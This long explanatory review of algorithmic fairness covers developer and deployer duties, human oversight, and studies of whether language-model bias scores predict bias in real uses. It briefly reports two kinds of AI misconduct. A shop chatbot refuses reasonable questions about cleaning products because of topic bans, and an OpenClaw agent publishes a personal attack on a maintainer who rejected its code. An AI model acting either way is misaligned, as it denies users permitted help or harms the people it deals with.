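Software designers tend to underestimate how hard it is to state goals. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials usually discover what they value by choosing between actual policies, rather than agreeing on values first and then finding a policy to match. But a machine-learning model needs an explicit objective from the start, and it may be written by engineers who have no authority to decide what it should be. In organ transplants, Narayanan says, the move to algorithms has favoured maximising the benefit from each organ over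 other moral considerations, with little public debate.

On policy, he wants researchers to weigh costs and benefits they usually leave out. The bail simulation described earlier suggested that better prediction could shrink the jail population without increasing missed court dates, but it did not address how much risk justifies jailing anyone. Stevenson and another legal scholar, Sandra Mayson, asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Other research he cites finds that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money on helping additional people than by spending it on predicting more precisely who needs help most.

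Individual cases call for discretion, because no policy anticipates everything. Judges sometimes override a risk score because a defendant is young and therefore less to blame, a factor the designers had not considered. A caseworker who meets an unusual case can rethink what the policy means, whereas a conventional model applies the rule it learned in training. Narayanan imagines software that could explain its decisions, correct errors in a person's data, handle some appeals and pass hard cases to a human. In August 2025 he thought this was still far from possible, though later progress in language models may have made that judgement out of date. His proposal is a research agenda, and he does not claim that anyone has shown it produces fairer decisions than repairing models.

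### Replies from the model's defenders

Some harms came from discriminatory models, and developers or users dealt with them. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned from ten years of the company's CVs to mark down those containing the word "women's". British police altered a tool for assessing offenders over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods, and Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements. Narayanan accepts all three examples, with some reservations, but says there are few like them and that none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny or legal pressure.

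His count probably misses some successes. A developer who finds and removes a bias before release causes no scandal, so nobody writes about it. A list of public controversies will therefore tend to contain the problems that model-level safeguards failed to prevent. This makes a short list of repairs weaker evidence that the movement is ineffective, though it doesn't show that there were many unseen successes.

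Another objection is that "change the institution" leaves a developer with nothing to do. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) reject both the "maximalist", who wants justice in societies instead of in algorithms, and the "minimalist", who attends only to a model's performance. They hold that if a model performs worse for systematically disadvantaged groups, that can be a moral fault in the model itself, whatever happens downstream, and that engineers are responsible for it. On this view, a diagnostic model that misses more illness in Black patients is open to criticism before any hospital buys it. This contradicts the claim of a category error, but not the claim that correcting the model may fail to correct the outcome.

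Selbst and colleagues do give developers a role, suggesting that they go through the traps in reverse order, beginning with whether to build anything. Developers who go ahead should include at least one social element in what they model, such as how judges respond to a score, and run pilot studies. If even that is impossible, they should state the limits of their results. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that nobody can design or run a complex system without abstraction, so the practical task is to find the abstractions that leave out something important. They examine the tender document for software that recommends jobs to users of a public employment service, looking for omissions at the level of the algorithm, daily operations, the organisation and wider institutions. A developer can do part of this work, but only an employment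 service can set up its own complaints channel.

Narayanan's position on metrics is also milder than his title suggests. In the textbook, he and his co-authors treat unequal error rates as a meaningful warning that the larger system may discriminate, but not as a constraint to satisfy. A developer who accepted this view would still measure bias, but would investigate its cause before adjusting anything, much as Black and colleagues recommend.

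A biased model can still be the main cause of an unfair result. In Webster's audit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the absurd financial terms correctly, but it scored the weakest of the three original CVs 8 points below the nameless version when the name suggested a white woman, and 24 points below when it suggested a Hispanic woman. An employer with a cut-off between those two scores would have rejected the CV with the Hispanic name and kept the other, though both listed the same experience. Kentucky's judges could depart from the risk assessment, and did so differently from county to county. By contrast, if an employer lets software automatically reject everyone below a cut-off, no recruiter sees those applicants, and any bias in the score directly affects the decision.

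## The case for dividing duties between developers and deployers

When software rejects applicants automatically, the developer produces the score and the employer chooses the cut-off. Either the score or the cut-off could cause an unfair result. Supporters of the third view want both the developer and the employer to have duties, because each knows things that the other needs and can't easily find out.

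Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe how knowledge of hiring tools is split between vendors and employers. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how employers use them, while employers choose and configure the tools but can't inspect the algorithms and often receive only a high-level summary. If a tool starts to recommend fewer women, the employer can't tell whether the cause is the vendor's latest update or a change in who is applying. Checking later may be impossible, since vendors don't always keep old versions of a model and employers don't always record their settings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI in general. Users understand best what would happen if a system failed, but they may not know about weaknesses already found by others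 earlier in the supply chain.

Sharma and Molamohammadi also seem to overstate the problem when they say that, even with full cooperation, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. An auditor with the vendor's model and the employer's records could test the two together, and they themselves recommend audits of roughly this kind. The third view needs only the weaker claim that neither party knows enough by itself.

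### Why fixed targets fail when the uses are unknown

Developers know least about how their models will be used when they build general-purpose AI, which can be used for many tasks, including some that nobody foresaw. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness rules for such models should prescribe what developers and deployers must find out and disclose, rather than what results they must achieve.

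Harms can be grouped into three levels. Model-level harm occurs when outputs are worse for some groups, as when software for detecting melanoma is more accurate on lighter skin. System-level harm occurs when people and organisations act on such outputs, for example when a doctor relies on the software and sends a patient home. Society-level harm occurs when many such decisions add up, and a whole population may receive worse care. A developer can measure model-level harm before release, but system-level harm appears only when an organisation uses the model, and society-level harm may be visible only across many organisations.

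Raman and colleagues reject the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule as a fixed target for general-purpose models. The threshold is meant for selecting people, but the same model may also translate letters or summarise medical notes. Even when it selects people, the right standard depends on the use, as the earlier comparison between hiring and jail showed.

Removing a behaviour from the model altogether can also block legitimate uses. If a developer trains a model never to produce racist language, the model may become useless for finding racial covenants, the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, give the example of a shop's chatbot that refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the developer of the underlying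 model ruled out those topics.

Raman and colleagues accept that a law for a particular field might set targets. The insurer in the earlier example knows what it uses its software for, so it could commit to an impact ratio, but the developer of a language model inside that software could not sensibly do so.

### What each party should find out and pass on

Raman and colleagues still expect developers to correct obvious faults, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. They also say developers should report how the model's behaviour varies with group attributes. Developers should study how their own choices affect later bias, including which biases remain after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. A developer that can't afford this research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it.

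The developer should also disclose which deployers use its model and in what fields. Otherwise, an investigator who finds discrimination in a product may not know which model it uses. Disclosure could also reveal that the same model influences decisions about a person's job, home and education, so a single flaw could disadvantage them in all three.

Deployers should disclose what people use the system for, which social groups those people belong to, and how the system stores and uses their past interactions to personalise its answers. They should also say whether they have modified the model. A deployer that modifies it substantially may take on a developer's duties as well.

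Deployers should test the system both before and after launch. Raman and colleagues want tests to use both real and artificial data, and to be run by both insiders and outsiders, because each kind misses something. Artificial cases can isolate one cause of a difference but may not resemble real life. Reports from users can reveal serious failures, but a rejected applicant may never learn that the system treats a whole group worse.

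Not all of this information needs to be public. People such as noncitizens may face danger if they identify themselves, so deployers could restrict group data to auditors and government agencies. Raman and colleagues don't currently ask developers to disclose their training data, partly because researchers don't yet know how to draw useful conclusions from it.

### One speech model in two uses

Speech recognition models consistently do worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Suppose a developer sells one that gets 8% of words wrong for one group of speakers and 16% for another. The developer tries to narrow the gap, then publishes the remaining difference and the recording conditions of the test. It has no selection rate to report because the model only transcribes speech and doesn't select people.

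A court uses the model to transcribe hearings. One missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a witness's evidence, and the error may enter the official record and influence later rulings. The court therefore needs to know which words the model gets wrong as well as how many. It could have clerks check sample transcripts from each group of speakers against the recordings, let lawyers challenge the transcript, and tell the developer what kinds of speech the model transcribes incorrectly.

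The insurer gets the same model as part of a product that scores video interviews. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this type as an example. Applicants record their answers, one module transcribes them, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

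The insurer can't work out from the published error rates how much transcription errors will affect the scores. To find out, it could transcribe a sample of interviews by hand and have the product score the corrected text. If the score gap between native and non-native speakers shrinks, transcription errors caused part of it. Any gap that remains must come from something else, such as the scoring module or the answers themselves. The insurer can run this test only if the firm that built the product lets it enter corrected text. The firm also has to pass on what the speech developer disclosed, or the insurer may never learn that accents are a problem.

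### What human oversight adds and needs

The insurer's test can reveal a pattern, but it won't rescue the applicant whose microphone failed this morning. For that, somebody must notice the problem and set the score aside. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. They stress that an organisation must assign people to this work and train them. Their hiring example has three overseers:

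| Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Audio quality, transcription errors and accents in individual interviews | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Technical performance, and shifts in scores for different groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring module |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the module or suggest solutions |

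The hiring manager can notice that the software misheard one applicant, but probably not that it mishears one group more often. The technician can see that pattern without knowing what any applicant said. Dividing duties between them works only if they report what they find to each other.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for an effective overseer, and Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The first condition excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The third includes being able to pay attention, which a dull or exhausting job can prevent.

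The hiring manager in the example has the authority to ignore a score, but knowing when to ignore it is harder. A warning tool monitors the share of words that the software gets wrong, but it can presumably only estimate that share, because an exact count would require a correct transcript. The manager also has to know that accents and bad audio can lower scores, which again depends on what the developer tells them.

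Gaube and colleagues say a bad evaluation could also go unnoticed because there are many applicants and limited time for checking. The manager's motivation is also doubtful, because they have to fill vacancies quickly as well as oversee the system. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict. A manager who must invite only the best candidates has a reason not to correct unfairness if the only way to correct it is to invite applicants who look less suitable. Requiring overseers to justify their decisions may make them more careful, but it may also discourage them from overriding a score they distrust if they can't explain why they distrust it.

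An employer can improve some of these conditions by giving the manager fewer cases or assigning a different overseer. But adding overseers can make it less clear who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they documented the roles in their hiring case, which had two designated overseers.

### Blaming the other party

Critics of divided duties expect developers and deployers to blame each other. A deployer can say that the developer's update caused the harm, while the developer says the deployer integrated the model badly. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment. They add that developers may impose non-negotiable contracts that disclaim responsibility. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes interviews by the researchers Widder and Nafus, who found that engineers took responsibility only for the components they controlled.

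Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. Their main example is OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to a software project, then published a personal attack on the maintainer who rejected it. The agent had an online identity that seemed human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it.

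Supporters can reply that developers and deployers will divide the work even if no one assigns them separate duties. When harm occurs, an investigator may be unable to establish who caused it. Specific duties would let the investigator also check whether the speech developer published its error rates and whether the insurer tested its scores. Sharma and Molamohammadi propose logging the model version, settings, cut-off and any human override behind each decision. They also want contracts to say who must repair which faults, how soon and at whose expense.

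Nguyen and colleagues allow for this reply, because they say accountability is impossible only under the current arrangement. The insurer is also much easier to hold to account than an anonymous person running an agent. And one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. According to Sterz and colleagues, everyone who had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm is responsible for it. If the developer and the insurer could both have prevented an unfair rejection, neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

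The reply is weaker where bargaining power is unequal. A small employer that depends on one of a few suppliers can't insist on better terms, so the duties would probably need the force of law.

### Disclosure without action

A developer could publish everything Raman and colleagues ask for and still sell a model that leads to unfair decisions. They concede that gathering information is "no guarantee of accountability" and can do harm if it exposes sensitive facts. But they cite a handful of cases in which audits led companies to change their models or public outcry led to the suspension of predictive policing systems. They also suggest requiring deployers to fix problems that users report.

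Making this last suggestion means largely accepting the objection, because any improvement would come mainly from the requirement to fix the problem. Disclosure would still help to show who has to fix what. Raman and colleagues also deny that sharing duties with deployers excuses developers, who often have the most control and resources.

### Blame without control

People who oversee an automated system can be blamed when it fails, even if they had little control over it. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

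One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on another reading that misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident. News coverage still focused on operator error.

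*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that oversight rules shift accountability from the agency leaders who decide how a system works to front-line staff with little power. A hiring manager who approves hundreds of automated rejections could end up in the same position as those staff. Oversight rules may also make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because someone is supposedly checking it.

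Sterz and colleagues offer a partial answer. They regard power, knowledge and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, and sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An overseer who lacks any of the three therefore is not an effective safeguard and cannot fairly be blamed. The insurer could check for all three before launch and, if any were missing, redesign the job or stop counting the manager as a safeguard.

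But Elish is describing where blame falls, not where it should fall. A definition won't stop an employer from blaming its recruiter, though evidence might. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. For the hiring manager, the equivalent evidence would be a log of how long each check took and what warnings appeared on the screen. If the log recorded 40 seconds per interview and no warning about bad audio, an investigator would have good reason to look at the people who designed the job and the software.

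## Does less bias in a language model mean less bias in its uses?

The insurer's hiring software may run on another firm's language model, and that firm may have published a bias score for it. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) note in *Bias in Language Models* that Google and Anthropic both tested their models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to draw out stereotypes. Anthropic also remarked on the improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2. If a better score meant less bias in every product that uses the model, a developer could do much of the work of reducing bias once for all its customers, as supporters of the first view hope.

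### Intrinsic and extrinsic measurement

Intrinsic bias is bias measured in the model itself, apart from any particular use. One test item asks "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and offers the answers "women" and "men". Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) use items like this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. The tester reads off the probability the model gives to each answer and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. The bias on that item is the difference:

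gap = |P(stereotyped answer) − P(other answer)|

A model that gives one answer 80% and the other 20% has a gap of 0.6, and a model with no preference has a gap of zero.

Extrinsic bias is bias measured in the results of a task, such as coreference resolution, which is working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer. If a program gets this sentence wrong more often than the same sentence with "he", it has an extrinsic bias against female farmers. Testers usually compare error rates between groups, as with the hiring tool in the first section.

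The two are now harder to tell apart, because a modern language model can answer the question about the farmer without any adaptation. Some researchers therefore call a test intrinsic if they run it before adapting the model and extrinsic if they run it afterwards. Lum and colleagues add that even an extrinsic test may not resemble real use. For example, few people ask a chatbot to guess whether an unnamed boy or girl is better at maths.

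### The first experiments

Early work concerned word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The most common intrinsic test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), starts by measuring which of two topics each word is closer to:

association(word) = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

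To calculate a WEAT score, the tester adds up the associations of male words such as "brother", subtracts the total for female words, and divides by the standard deviation. Many researchers assumed that lowering this score would make applications fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no research confirming this when they wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

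They made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving words around in the finished embedding. Each time, they measured WEAT again and trained a program to resolve pronouns in English or detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and bias in these tasks. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation when the embeddings were made with word2vec and none when they were made with fastText. For hate speech in English, WEAT scores correlated positively with missed cases under one way of changing the bias and negatively under the other. The embedding method could also reverse the direction of the bias. Before any changes, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, and 4 points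 lower with word2vec.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, applied a method called SentDebias to RoBERTa, a language model that developers usually adapt by fine-tuning. SentDebias estimates which part of the model's internal numbers encodes gender and removes it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on more than 400,000 online biographies to predict people's occupations. SentDebias reduced measured intrinsic bias, but the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography, however strongly they had applied the method.

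They also fine-tuned copies of the model that started from random numbers, and so had no bias from earlier training. The pattern of bias across occupations was nearly the same as in the pre-trained model, with a correlation of 0.93. The fine-tuning data explained much more of the bias than the model's intrinsic bias did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A cut in intrinsic bias as large as the one SentDebias achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

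Yet evening out the pronouns in the fine-tuning data barely helped either. In a second task, flagging toxic comments, Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. This removed the original pattern of bias only in models that had not been pre-trained. The ordinary pre-trained RoBERTa still labelled the word "gay" alone as toxic, presumably because of how people use it on the web. A model can evidently learn the same bias from both its pre-training and fine-tuning data, so a developer who cleans only one may see little change.

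### Why later studies disagreed

Other studies gave mixed results. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reduced bias through an extra round of fine-tuning before adapting the model to new tasks. Steed and colleagues report that this helped reduce bias in the later tasks. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* and found mostly weak correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, found a consistent positive correlation for one intrinsic test. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, tried three ways of reducing intrinsic bias, none of which consistently changed extrinsic bias when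 used alone.

Studies disagree partly because intrinsic tests give conflicting results. When Tokpo and colleagues applied SentDebias to the language model BERT, measured bias fell on a test based on probabilities but rose on a test derived from WEAT. A different debiasing method had the opposite effect on both. They also trained a classifier to predict gender from the models' internal numbers, and concluded that debiasing can hide gender information instead of removing it. Some experiments may have failed to find transfer because debiasing had not removed the bias from the model.

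Tokpo and colleagues make this criticism of Steed's work in particular. They say that SentDebias works in a way that will produce low scores on the type of test Steed used, although a corrected version of the test also gave SentDebias the best score. The criticism weakens Steed's evidence about debiasing but doesn't affect the result for models that started from random numbers.

Tests may also measure different things. Cao and colleagues compared an embedding test based on pleasant and unpleasant words with the toxicity of what models wrote about men and women. The correlation was 0.21, and it rose to 0.91 when they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones. Most of their other corrections had little effect. For stereotypes about race, limiting both tests to the same groups raised the correlation only from −0.18 to 0.08.

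Deployers can often adjust how random a model's text is, and this routine setting can change an extrinsic score. When Cao and colleagues increased the randomness of text from an older model, GPT-2, the share of sentences rated negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Elsafoury and colleagues blamed unbalanced test data. In their collection of online comments, both the number of comments and the share that were toxic varied by group. They made a balanced set by swapping identity words, for example turning a comment about white people into one about Black people. On the balanced set, scores on CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, correlated positively with every measure of unfairness, which they did not do consistently on the original set. But with only three models and three types of bias, the correlations rest on very few data points. Another intrinsic test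 correlated negatively even on the balanced data, and SentDebias mostly failed to make the models fairer.

The studies also addressed different questions. Cao and colleagues asked whether models with less intrinsic bias were also less biased in use. Steed and colleagues asked whether the occupations with the strongest stereotypes before fine-tuning also had the largest gaps afterwards. A bias can keep its pattern across occupations while its size changes a lot, so the two questions can have different answers. A deployer choosing a model by its published score needs the answer to Cao and colleagues' question.

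### Standard tests and ordinary writing tasks

Lum and colleagues examined this question in seven models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Their standard tests included sentences like the one about the farmer and a simpler check of whether the model continued a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. For comparison, the models wrote three kinds of text for each of 40 occupations: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the job, made-up profiles of typical users of a product, and reading exercises for people learning English. The researchers counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

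They used three measures. "Stereotype" is how much more often the texts gave an occupation its majority gender than the other. "Neutrality" is how far, on average, each occupation was from an even gender split, and "skew" is the overall lean towards men. A model that makes every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man could have no skew and still be as far from neutral as possible.

On the standard tests, the middle-sized Llama 2 was the least biased of the three sizes on every measure. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, on neutrality in the English exercises and on skew in the bedtime stories. Picking a size at random would find the least biased model in three of nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a fair result on stories would not have identified the best model for English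 exercises.

This is fairly strong evidence against choosing a model by its score on a standard test, but it covers only gender and occupation, and only two families of models, which developers replaced long ago. Lum and colleagues also wrote their own prompts instead of collecting them from users.

### Models adapted by prompting

Many deployers write a prompt for a language model instead of retraining it. The prompt describes the task and sometimes includes a few worked examples. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied four models used this way: two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The researchers tested them on 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. In half the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person. For each occupation, they subtracted the rate at which the model chose it for a female pronoun from the rate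 for a male pronoun.

They first measured this by having the models continue the text, then by using multiple-choice prompts. Across the 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a separate set of questions, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age bias, but the lower bound was only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

Using the same sentences and the same measure on both sides of the comparison avoids the mismatches in the earlier studies. But it also makes a high correlation easier to get, because the models answered questions about the same sentences in two formats. The result shows that a model's stereotypes persist under multiple-choice prompting, but it doesn't show that they will carry over to a different task, such as scoring CVs.

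A high correlation also does not mean that the amount of bias stayed the same. In the larger Llama 3, average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a multiple-choice prompt, although the same occupations still leaned the same way. The ranking of the models changed too. The smaller Llama 3 was the most biased of the four before prompting, at 37%, and the second least biased when the prompt included worked examples, at 26%. Prompting preserved the pattern of bias within each model, but the ranking of models was less stable, so Sivakumar's findings are compatible with those of Lum and colleagues.

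Deployers usually also add their own standing instructions, called a system prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues tested something similar by adding text to their questions or changing how they asked them. The table gives results for the smaller Llama 3. Bias is the average difference between male and female pronouns, and accuracy covers only sentences with one right answer.

| Change to the prompt | Bias | Accuracy |
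|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| An irrelevant statement, such as "all people are alive" | 28.9% | 95.3% |
| An instruction meant to reduce bias | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| A request to explain stereotyping before answering | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| A first question with neutral placeholders, then the original words | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| A statement that all people in an occupation are of the less expected gender | 18.1% | 87.9% |
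| The same statement with "most" instead of "all" | 9.3% | 96.0% |

The plain instruction, which is probably what most deployers would try, made little difference. The statements about "all" or "most" people worked partly by reversing the stereotypes. The correlation with the original bias became negative, so the model tended to link men with the jobs it had linked with women. An employer who copied this method could disadvantage a different group.

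The changes also worked differently on other models. The question with placeholders reduced the correlation with the original bias to 0.69 in the smaller Llama 3, but left it at 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts. Their figures give this only mixed support, because the correlation stayed at 0.88 in the larger Llama 3, which had the strongest reasoning of the four.

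A real system prompt is longer and mostly about the task, so the insurer can't use these results to predict how much its own instructions would change the bias. But the results suggest that it should test the model with those instructions in place, and again after changing them.

### Debiasing a model before it makes decisions

Arzaghi and colleagues tested the developer's side of the question by reducing gender bias in three small models and then using the models to make predictions about people. Their method retrains the model on questions like the one about loans, making the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely, and penalises any remaining difference between the two. A further penalty keeps the model's answers to neutral questions close to what they were.

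Without the penalty on the difference, Google's Gemma 2 went from giving the stereotyped answer a probability of 81% to giving it almost none, so the bias reversed. A common form of preference training reduced the gap in Llama 3.1 only from 0.56 to 0.51.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original and debiased versions to predict from a written description whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the gap on the loan-type questions and two gaps in the income predictions. The selection-rate gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income. The error-rate gap is the one the "equalized odds" standard is meant to close.

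| Model | Intrinsic gap | Selection-rate gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.61 → 0.09 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.42 → 0.03 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

Debiasing removed 85% to 93% of the intrinsic gap, 7% to 11% of the error-rate gap and only 2% to 3% of the selection-rate gap, a change that an employer looking at selection rates would hardly have noticed.

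The researchers also made predictions about employment and credit, and tried a second set-up in which a simple statistical model used the language model's internal numbers. Across the three tasks and two set-ups, results improved in 47 of 54 comparisons. Six of the seven exceptions were on the credit data, the smallest of the three datasets. There the fine-tuned Llama's selection-rate gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118 and its error-rate gap from 0.130 to 0.240. A developer who saw only the intrinsic score would have reported a large improvement, even though the model had become less fair at judging credit.

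These results are more encouraging than those of Steed and colleagues, perhaps because the methods differed. Arzaghi and colleagues retrained the whole model before adapting it, then fine-tuned it by training a small addition while keeping the model's weights fixed. SentDebias, by contrast, makes a correction that may be superficial. The task may also have mattered, because the income descriptions stated each person's sex, so the model could directly apply what it had learned about men and women, while the biographies had no pronouns.

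The largest gains came from combining work on the model with work on the deployer's data. In the employment task, Llama's selection-rate gap was 0.084 when the simple statistical model made the prediction. Debiasing the language model reduced the gap to 0.071, and adding a gender-switched copy of each training record reduced it to 0.080. Doing both reduced it to 0.014. The pattern was similar for the other two models. This fits Steed's finding that a model can learn the same bias from two sources, and it supports giving duties to both developers and deployers. But combining methods can also reduce accuracy. On the credit task, Gemma's accuracy fell from 67% to 48% when the researchers combined debiasing with extra prompts asking the model to correct itself.

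### Lower scores in other languages

A low score may not even mean that the model has weaker preferences. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) compared ten open models in English and seven other languages, using 362 English test items and machine translations of them. One item says that a nurse has finished a night shift and compares "She was exhausted from caring for patients all night" with the same sentence about a man. The score is:

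score = P(stereotyped) ÷ [P(stereotyped) + P(counter-stereotyped)]

Each P is a typical probability per word or word fragment, and a score of 0.5 means no preference. The average score in English was 0.536. Every model scored lower in every other language (70 comparisons), and the average fell to about 0.506 in Hindi. Rewording the English items moved the average by about 0.008. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than that, but the drop in Spanish was not.

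Kumar's scores for individual items do not show that the models are fairer in Hindi, although an auditor might conclude that they are. Weaker preferences in other languages would have put scores closer to 0.5, but the average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in most of the others. Hindi's figure was lower only because its longer sentences diluted the difference. Translation did change the items on which the models showed a preference. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording in English, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation.

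An average score can hide strong preferences on individual items. A model that scores 0.8 on one item and 0.2 on another has the same average as a model that scores 0.5 on both, but the first has two strong preferences. Some of these preferences may be stereotypes that matter in the other language but that an American test doesn't label as stereotypes.

Poor translation explains only part of the drop. Some translations were wrong, such as one that turned the name Ebony into the word for the wood. But the drop was nearly as large on the 69% of translations that a language model rated fully faithful. No native speaker reviewed the translations, so Kumar can't say whether the models have different associations in each language or whether translation changes what an item expresses.

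Kumar also found that simple programming mistakes could make the differences between languages disappear. One mistake reversed the labels in a popular test, so that stereotyped sentences counted as their opposites. When Kumar put this and another labelling mistake back into the analysis, English scored 0.49 and no other language differed reliably from it. Neither mistake produces an error message, so an auditor who made them would have no warning that the reassuring result was wrong.

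### What a low score lets a deployer infer

A model's bias is most likely to carry over to its uses when the deployer doesn't change the model's weights and the task resembles the test, with the same groups, the same kind of judgement and the same language. It may also carry over more easily when each case states the person's sex or race. Bias is less predictable when the deployer fine-tunes the model on its own records, because this can bring back a bias that the developer removed. Bias in long pieces of writing is also hard to predict from short test items.

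Suppose the insurer can choose between two language models with stereotype scores of 0.51 and 0.54. The scores show that the first leaned less, on average, towards the stereotypes in that test, as the test words them. The insurer can't infer that the first would be fairer to its applicants, because Lum and colleagues found that such rankings did no better than chance even on simple writing tasks. It also can't infer that the first model has only weak preferences, since strong ones may cancel out. Webster's audit showed that a model may also look neutral because it barely evaluates anyone.

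Results for individual occupations or groups would help the insurer more than an average would. In Sivakumar's experiments, an occupation that leaned male before prompting nearly always leaned male afterwards. If a developer disclosed that its model links accountants with men, the insurer would know to check its accounting vacancies first. It could run the same CVs with male and female names through the finished product, using its own instructions and cut-off. Lum and colleagues needed 1,200 texts per task from each Llama model, so a large employer should be able to run such a test.

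## Do fairness tests passed before launch hold in use?

A hiring product that treats test CVs fairly may treat later applicants less fairly if they differ from the test cases. The fullest evidence comes from pymetrics, a hiring vendor mentioned earlier. The company said it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before launch, and it paid outside researchers to check that claim. It later gave other researchers its records of how the models had scored millions of real applicants.

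### How pymetrics built a model

pymetrics scores people on how they play 12 or 16 online games. The company says the games measure traits such as trust, altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Nobody wins or loses, and the software records how each person plays.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company used game results from three sets of people to build a model for an employer's vacancy.

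| Set | Who is in it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In group | Usually 50 to 100 of the employer's current staff who do the job well | Examples of what the model should look for |
| Out group | Earlier players who resemble the likely applicants | Examples for comparison |
| Bias group | Usually over 10,000 earlier players who volunteered their race and sex, in equal proportions | Testing the model for bias |

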